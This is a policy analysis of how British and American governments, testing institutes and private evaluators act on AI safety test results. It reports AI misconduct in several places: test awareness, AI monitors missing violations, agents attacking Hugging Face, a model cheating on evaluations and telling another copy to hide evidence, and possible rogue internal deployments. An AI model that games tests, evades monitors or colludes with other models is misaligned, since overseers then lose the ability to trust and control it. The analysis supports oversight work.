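In 2026 British ministers acted on alarming test results within days, but mostly by issuing warnings and requests. The American government showed it could push a company into taking its models offline almost at once, but it hasn't said how much its own testers' findings count in such decisions. Neither government has published a rule linking a particular test result to a particular response.

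### From a test result to a decision

A correct assessment protects people only if several other steps succeed. Testers have to report the result with its uncertainty, get it to someone with authority, and convince that person that it matters. The decision-maker then needs a lawful response prepared in advance and people who can carry it out in time.

Suppose there are five such steps, counting the test itself, and each works 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole chain works 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Perfect testing would raise that only to 41%, while improving every step to 90% would raise it to 59%. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a minister who trusts an institute is more likely both to read its findings and to act on them. Still, a government that spends only on testing will soon get little for the extra money.

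| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | AISI | CAISSI; the National Security Agency runs classified hacking tests |
| Receiving the result | AI Taskforce, AI minister, prime minister | Commerce Secretary and, by recent accounts, White House officials |
| Responding | Ministers, mostly by request | Commerce Department through export controls; the president |
| Published trigger for a response | None | None; a classified test decides which models the government reviews |

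AISI's route to the prime minister became shorter in July 2026. Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, dismantled the institute's parent ministry, DSIT, and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet. Four days later, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), former science minister Patrick Vallance became chair of a new AI Taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister and took over responsibility for the institute. At the end of November, the institute's website still named DSIT as its parent ministry.

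### Britain's letter to business

The open letter of April 2026 went out two days after AISI published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview and eight days after Anthropic announced the model. That is much faster than the two weeks allowed for a decision in the earlier time budget. Ministers didn't need a new law, new money or a company's consent to write to business leaders.

However, a letter can't make anyone fix their software, and ministers can't easily find out who acted on it. The letter's claim about doubling times was also broader than AISI's finding about hacking, so a bank that took it literally might have prepared for the wrong thing.

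In late November a cyber attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators were still at work. He asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences only after this attack, more than seven months after the letter to business, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

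### The letter of 29 November

In a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

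ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter, summarises much of its evidence.

| Evidence in the letter | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Each OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day early in 2026 | OpenAI |
| AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
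| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using internal company data |
| GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs | AISI's tests |
| When checking another model's records, Astra missed 19% of known violations, or 51% if it could also read that model's reasoning | AISI's tests |

AISI's own tests show that models are getting harder to supervise. The institute had to rely on what companies disclosed or let METR see for the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. Its warning about in-house models therefore depended on what the companies were willing to share.

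Some of the evidence had been available for months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the letter included AISI's estimates from February of how fast hacking ability was growing. Ministers had quoted similar figures in April, but Britain had since changed prime minister. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. A new leader may need to hear old findings again, which takes time even if the institute works perfectly.

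Burnham probably knew the main points before the letter arrived. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. On 30 November he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and said he would publish it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript posted by the MP Liam Byrne, shows that Burnham also read out the directors' statement that how far the process would go was highly uncertain. Unlike in April, the public heard about the uncertainty along with the warning.

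### What the government did next

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would commit countries to four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
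- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its leaders' summit is that November. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow about tenfold in the year before that summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

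The domestic measures deal mainly with cyber attacks. Ministers promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and some IT suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. They will also add a commitment to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services, and publish a national cyber plan on 9 December. These measures could reduce the damage from a model good at hacking, but they don't let officials inspect or slow the in-house work the letter was about. The prime minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

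This may be the most Britain can do alone, since the American government has more power over the main developers. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the British government was struggling to agree how far its own rules should go and which risks they should cover. Until it decides which risks require a response, it will find it hard to prepare one for a test result.

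Parliament, which would have to pass any binding rules, has slower access to the institute. In September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and what reporting requirements applied (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Another committee complained, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, that AISI had left its July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when members would be away.

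### Did the American centre stop publishing?

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings. He supported a larger role for the National Security Agency but asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had used its public reports to warn businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

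The centre went on to publish its assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between 17 July and 17 September. But on 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. The publication record and the report can't both be wholly right. A complete ban either never took effect or lasted less than six weeks.

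The three reports that followed Budd's letter were all about Chinese models, so officials may have restricted only findings about American ones. Such a restriction would have changed little in what the centre published, because it was already reporting only on Chinese models. The gap between September and November is weak evidence of a new halt, since the centre had previously gone more than four months between reports on named models.

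Secrecy can be reasonable, because a detailed public account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and officials may need to patch government systems first. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when the government may share its classified assessments with AI developers and researchers. But the people who must act on a warning about hacking include hospital IT staff and the maintainers of free software, most of whom have no security clearance. They would need an unclassified version, even if it left out the method of attack.

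Outsiders also can't tell whether a bad result requires anyone to act, because the White House decided not to release its testing framework (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026).

### Moving the testers closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions. The November report, which relied on two anonymous former officials, described a looser arrangement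 in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that White House staff could soften findings to please the technology industry, or change them for political reasons. The administration's quick removal of Collin Burns and its reported request about British testers give them some reason for concern.

Others think moving the centre closer to the president could give it more influence and perhaps more money. This is also plausible, because its budget is small and it seems to have had little influence on earlier decisions. A finding that reaches the president's science adviser within a day is more useful than an independent one that nobody with authority reads.

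Britain's experience suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders without being silenced. AISI answers to a taskforce under the prime minister, and Burnham published its letter the day after it arrived. But the letter supported a policy that he wanted to announce. A better test for either country would be a report that embarrassed its government or, in America, one that threatened a leading company's product launch. If CAISSI published such a report while answering to the White House, fears about its independence would look much weaker.

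The new reporting line also began to change almost immediately. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported Cairncross's departure on 20 November, less than six weeks after news of the plan. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the office until the Senate considered Kirsten Davies, the president's choice for the job. Clayton was already coordinating the government's AI policy, and having one person in all three roles could speed up a decision, but it also gives that person more to do in an emergency.

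The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and public bodies defend their computers, and it would have to warn infrastructure operators. The June order gave its director a part in designing the classified tests. Yet Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the administration had left CISA out of public discussions of its new AI task force. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency also had no permanent head at the time.

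### What could a government do within days?

AISI and CAISI can advise a government to delay a model, but neither can order a delay. Other officials would have to act, using laws that Congress and Parliament mostly wrote for other purposes.

| Measure | Who can take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the public or write to companies | Either government | Nobody has to act on the warning |
| Stop using a model in government | Either government, for its own departments | Doesn't affect private users |
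| Order American federal civilian agencies to patch or disconnect systems | CISA | Doesn't cover companies or hospitals |
| Restrict exports of a model | US Commerce Department | Aimed at foreign access, so an odd fit for a danger at home |
| Make emergency regulations | British ministers | Needs an actual or imminent emergency, and quick approval by Parliament |

The export directive that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline is the clearest example of fast action in 2026. A president could also use emergency economic powers against a threat from abroad. But those powers do not cover informational materials, and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer that had published a model's weights could try a similar argument. Blocking downloads would also not affect copies that people already had.

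Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent and ordinary law is inadequate, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers didn't use these powers even during COVID-19. A test showing that a model could attack a hospital might not count as an imminent emergency, and the regulations would be difficult to enforce against servers in America. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would give ministers a more practical power to direct essential services to protect themselves when national security is at risk.

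The European Commission comes closer to being able to order a delay. Besides demanding a model for testing, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But it can do this only once the model is on the European market, and it would probably need weeks to build its case.

In the United States, a company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people must notify the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days, during which the agency can order it to hold off. The voluntary review of AI models can last as long, but the reviewers cannot order a delay. If they could, the government could act on a preliminary result and finish the assessment while the model was on hold. A preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. If getting access took another week, a hold could begin after two weeks, compared with six weeks for a decision under the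 earlier time budget.

If one agency both tests models and issues orders, developers could challenge its orders in court, so its staff might wait for stronger evidence before reporting a danger. This is another reason to keep testers and enforcers separate. If a minister or another agency could impose a short hold, the testers could report weak early signs without having to prove a legal case.

### Thresholds and rehearsals

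Companies have set thresholds for their own models. OpenAI recently rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a model that rating, according to ai-monitor. Neither Britain nor the United States has announced what it would do when a model reaches such a level.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain, the United States and more than 20 other countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none. The classified American test sets a threshold, but only for review, so a government could identify a dangerous model immediately and still have no plan for responding to it.

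*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would fill this gap with a public hazard scale, like the categories that determine safeguards at nuclear sites. Standards experts, national laboratories, and security and health agencies would define the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. Each level would come with required safeguards, and the agencies would publish the scale within six months. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would triple in that time, so the levels would have to describe dangerous abilities rather than scores on today's tests.

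A threshold also needs to be based on enough test runs. Suppose a government decided to act whenever a model completed a simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger the rule only 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% would still trigger it 18% of the time. A sensible rule would start with a small, reversible step, such as warning infrastructure operators, and require more test runs before anything drastic.

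Rehearsals could show whether officials know whom to call and which powers they have. In 2024 CISA ran two discussion exercises with AI companies and other agencies, which led to a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. The exercises were useful preparation for an attack, but a dangerous test result raises different questions, such as who has the power to delay a launch. Neither government has announced an exercise that starts with such a result, though either may have held one in secret.

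An exercise helps only if officials fix the problems it reveals. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Much of the follow-up work was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

### Could a trusted institute make things worse?

A government that trusts its testers may relax when they find nothing. Britain made a similar mistake with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In February 1989 an expert group led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the disease was unlikely to harm people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Officials cited the reassuring part for years. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, and the resulting illness killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry later found that officials had lost sight of the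 warning.

AI testers could cause a similar problem with much less time to notice it. Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 was far too low, and staff had reason to doubt it partly because outsiders were already calling the model dangerous. Without an institute, officials might have listened to those outsiders from the start, but they might also have listened to a developer that called its model safe, which is a good reason to have an independent test. An institute can reduce the danger by reporting, with every reassuring result, what it didn't test and how hard it tried.

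A test result can carry an expiry date. If a danger begins at tasks *m* times longer than the best current models can do, and task length doubles every *D* months, the margin lasts for *D* × log₂(*m*) months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold margin lasts about seven months and a margin of 1.5 lasts about two. A sudden jump would end the margin sooner, so officials should treat the date as the latest time to test again.

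The other worry is that officials will put off a decision until the institute has finished studying the problem. Waiting makes sense when better evidence could prevent an expensive mistake, and AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the November letter, says that AI research could slow down as well as speed up. But harm can accumulate during the study. A temporary measure is worth taking at once if:

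probability that the danger is real × harm per day × days of study > cost of the measure

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and need two more weeks to be sure. If a two-week restriction would prevent the harm and cost £50 million, ministers should impose it if they expect a dangerous model to cause more than about £18 million of harm a day. They can lift it if the tests come back clean. An institute that reports only when certain would never give them that choice, so it needs permission to send ministers a rough probability early and correct it later.

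## Could private evaluators, reserve experts or allied governments do the job instead?

Outsiders can do much of a testing institute's work, sometimes faster. Private evaluators, reserve experts, allied institutes and AI models could each save a government weeks between a model's release and a decision. But most of these substitutes work only if a permanent team has already prepared the tests and can tell when an answer is wrong. The main exceptions are independent non-profits and allied institutes, which can assess a model even if the government has no testers, provided someone else gives them access to it.

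### Private evaluators

METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, is better funded than the American testing centre. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, seven times the centre's yearly appropriation. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a lot of free model access. Governments already pay for some of its work. AISI is a donor, and the European AI Office has contracted it to help assess loss of control.

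A private evaluator can choose which models to test. METR published an evaluation of DeepSeek R1 on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after the model's release, without DeepSeek's involvement. The American centre took more than eight months, largely because it had no instruction to test Chinese models.

METR also kept its access when AISI lost it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 cites METR's tests to support the company's view that the model poses a low risk from automated AI research. On 22 September METR summarised its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to withhold from British testers. METR was only a partial replacement for AISI, because its work on Mythos 5.1 concerned AI research and British officials had more reason to worry about hacking.

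METR has even tested models that companies had not released. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR read the models' raw reasoning and told it how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make that deployment very hard to stop. Because the assessment didn't depend on a planned launch, it could give officials an earlier warning than a pre-release test would.

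The companies still had a lot of control. Any participant could have left the exercise silently, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did. METR let participants remove private details, and its need for good relations with them affected which removals it challenged. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

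AISI depends on developers' permission too. Its main difference from a non-profit is that the government can change the law when a company refuses. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR investigated for six days, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* (2026). OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation, which one policy expert quoted by Fortune (2026) compared to an aircraft maker limiting a crash inquiry. Two other experts, quoted by Common Dreams, said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They wanted a federal body that could compel evidence and bring in specialists such as METR.

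Private evaluators can give companies unwelcome advice. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, changed the training and released a later version, but Apollo had no power to require any of this.

Companies can also build tests for a government to use. Scale AI, which makes tests and training data, announced a research agreement with the American centre in February 2025. The agreement's first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out 20 months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions with ambiguous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions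 correctly. The best reached about 67%. Models answered most questions even when they recognised a possible misuse.

The government now has a chemistry baseline, so a new model that scored 95% would stand out at once. Scale has kept the questions private to stop models from training on them. But 20 months is far too long to wait for a test that officials need after a jump. A model's good answers also don't show what a novice could make in a laboratory. Scale may also have a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Scale's policy head says the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

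A non-profit would not normally see intelligence on who is misusing a model, or the National Security Agency's classified hacking test. It may also be easier to attack than a government agency. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

### Licensed verifiers and the lesson of Boeing

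Some lawmakers want to license private testers. California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets out how independent organisations can check whether AI systems comply with state law, and a second law creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and hold both verifiers and developers to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues that verifiers could keep improving their methods, whereas a statute would fix those methods in place.

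Competition could also weaken the tests. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier that passes more models will win more customers. The licensing agency then has to recheck some of the work, and for that it needs testers about as good as the verifiers' own.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used a similar arrangement. It lets manufacturers' own employees do some certification work on its behalf because it can't employ enough engineers to check everything. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on that movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it gave the FAA still used the lower figure.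 Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported on the certification in October 2019. It found that delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by a House committee, 39% of respondents had perceived such pressure.

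Licensed AI verifiers would work for separate firms, which should reduce that pressure, but they could still fear losing a customer. The FAA's lack of knowledge is the more relevant warning. AI developers also change their products late, as Anthropic did when it gave AISI a second, stronger version of Mythos Preview. An agency that approved a verifier's plan and then stopped following the model could miss a change as important as the one to MCAS.

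Delegation can still save time, because a verifier that already works with a developer has its access and tools in place, but the government also needs its own experts. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress in 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and to assign its own safety advisers to them. Both duties add to the regulator's work.

### A reserve of outside experts

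Britain already calls on outside scientists in emergencies. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no fixed membership, and the government's chief scientific adviser brings together the experts each crisis needs. On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. A standing British committee on respiratory viruses met 13 days later, and SAGE met nine days after that.

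The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve, created under a law that took effect in 2025, pays approved private firms to be on call and lets governments request their help after a serious attack. Officials must answer a request within 48 hours. Unused services can be converted into preparation work. This would suit an AI reserve too, since its members could write harder tests in quiet months. The EU's AI Act also provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have a comparable reserve for testing models.

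By the earlier time budget, a reserve appears fast enough for hacking only if tests, secure computers and access agreements are ready before the experts arrive. If experts arrived within three weeks, as SAGE did, and then followed the six-week process from access to decision, ministers could decide in week nine. Hacking skills take 17 to 30 weeks to reach open-weight models. But Britain's taskforce needed about 22 weeks to get from its first experienced team to testing unreleased models. Adding that delay would push the decision to week 31, just past the longest estimate.

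The government must also be able to use the experts on its list. Suppose the list has 200 names, of whom 20% hold a current security clearance, 40% have no financial tie to a developer and half are free in a given month. If these conditions are independent, only eight people meet all three (200 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5). These percentages are guesses, and the real number could be smaller, because the people who know most about the newest models tend to work for developers or own stock in them.

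The US Army faced this problem when it recruited technology executives as part-time officers in June 2025. The first four included Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product. They could advise the Army on using AI, but a government couldn't credibly ask them to judge their own company's model or a rival's.

Under a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists in October, federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess frontier models. These centres have secure buildings and existing government contracts, and limits on outside work keep them from relying on developers' money. Security agencies would still make the final decision. The centres are probably the best available source of testers with both clearance and independence, although they may have few people with recent frontier experience. According to the proposal,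 adding an assessor would take extra time and resources.

Former institute staff, such as Geoffrey Irving, would be another good source of reserve experts. Keeping 20 of them available for ten days a year each, at £1,000 a day, would cost £200,000 a year, or about 0.3% of the £60 million planned for AISI in 2026/27. They would already know AISI's tests, but this would help only while AISI kept using similar ones.

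### Pooling among governments

The AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to an international network of government testing bodies that dates from 2024. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

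Its joint tests have mainly helped members agree on methods. In the November 2024 pilot, members ran tests on two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results. The lessons Singapore AISI describes are about procedure rather than the model. The next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published that July, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The AI Security Institute's list of participants for that exercise does not include the United States.

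This work could prevent mistakes in an emergency. Japan's institute badly underestimated GLM-5.3 because of its software settings, and a shared set-up that another member had already checked might have prevented the error. But agreeing on methods is slow, and members have different aims. In February NIST (2026) said the American centre would use the network to promote good measurement and "advocate for U.S. interests".

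Cooperation between two institutes has produced findings faster, with their joint assessment of Kimi K3 taking a week. The United States also benefits from work it doesn't do itself. In July, Transformer reported that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

Governments could save more staff time by giving each new model to just one institute, but they would lose a useful check on the results. CAISI and Japan's institute got almost the same ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2, which gave officials a reason to trust both. It would be safer for two institutes to split the long tests and each repeat a few of the other's.

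A country that relies on an ally also relies on whoever controls the ally's access to models. While AISI was waiting for Mythos 5.1 in September, any country that depended on AISI for a warning would have had to wait too. The United States is most likely to want the first look when a model is unusually powerful, so an ally's access is least secure for the models that matter most. The Straits Times described October's reported reversal as a sign of a softer American stance, but that stance could harden again.

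A country that can't afford its own institute should still join the network. Joining lets it avoid most of the hiring delay and get results it couldn't produce alone. But it needs at least a few staff who can ask why an ally's model failed a test, or whether the result applies to the systems its own hospitals use.

### Using AI to test AI

The institutes already automate most scoring, some attacks on safeguards and much of the search for cheating. According to Smith, the American centre has worked on using one AI model to grade another's answers. It has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks.

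Even if AI did the testing and interpretation instantly, it would save only three of the six weeks. Access and the ministers' decision would still take the other three.

Some results also need human judgment. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The measured time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Software could apply any of these rules, but METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

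AI testers can also share a blind spot with the model they are checking. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's records for AISI, it missed 19% of known violations. If a second checker is equally good, the chance that both miss a violation is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

*p* is the chance that one checker misses a violation, and *ρ* measures how closely two checkers' mistakes match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *p* is 19%, both checkers miss 3.6% of violations when *ρ* is 0, 11% when it is 0.5, and 19% when it is 1. Two copies of the same model would probably make nearly identical mistakes.

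Models might also cover for each other. METR reports that OpenAI's records of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to tell another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. An institute can reduce this risk by using checkers from different companies, but their models may have learned from similar data. It could run an open-weight checker on its own computers, but the checker would usually be months behind the model it was checking. Either way, staff won't know how far to trust the checkers unless they plant violations in test records and see which ones the checkers miss.

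### How small could the permanent team be?

The table combines these supplements with the earlier time budget, assuming reserve experts arrive in three weeks, AI does testing and interpretation instantly, and an ally or non-profit needs one extra week to share its results.

| Supplement | Weeks to a decision with no permanent team | With a permanent team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 6 |
| AI testing | 29 | 3 |
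| Reserve experts | 31 | 6, with extra staff from week 3 |
| Results from an ally or non-profit | 7, if it has access and shares them | 6, with a second result to compare |

Automated testing and reserve experts depend most on a permanent team, because without one they save almost no time. Licensed verifiers also need one, because somebody has to license them and check their work. A government without its own testers can use results from an ally or non-profit, but it then depends on their access and judgment, and may not know which questions to ask.

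The permanent team could be much smaller than AISI. Suppose it had three specialists in each of hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. If each had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the team would have a 0.8% chance of losing all three in a particular field that year, and about a 3% chance of losing all three in at least one of the four. Eight engineers to maintain the tests and secure computers would bring the team to 20. At $350,000 each, they would cost $7 million a year before other overheads, within the American centre's $10 million appropriation. But a team that small could do little testing of its own, and it would need enough authority to make companies, contractors and other agencies answer its questions.
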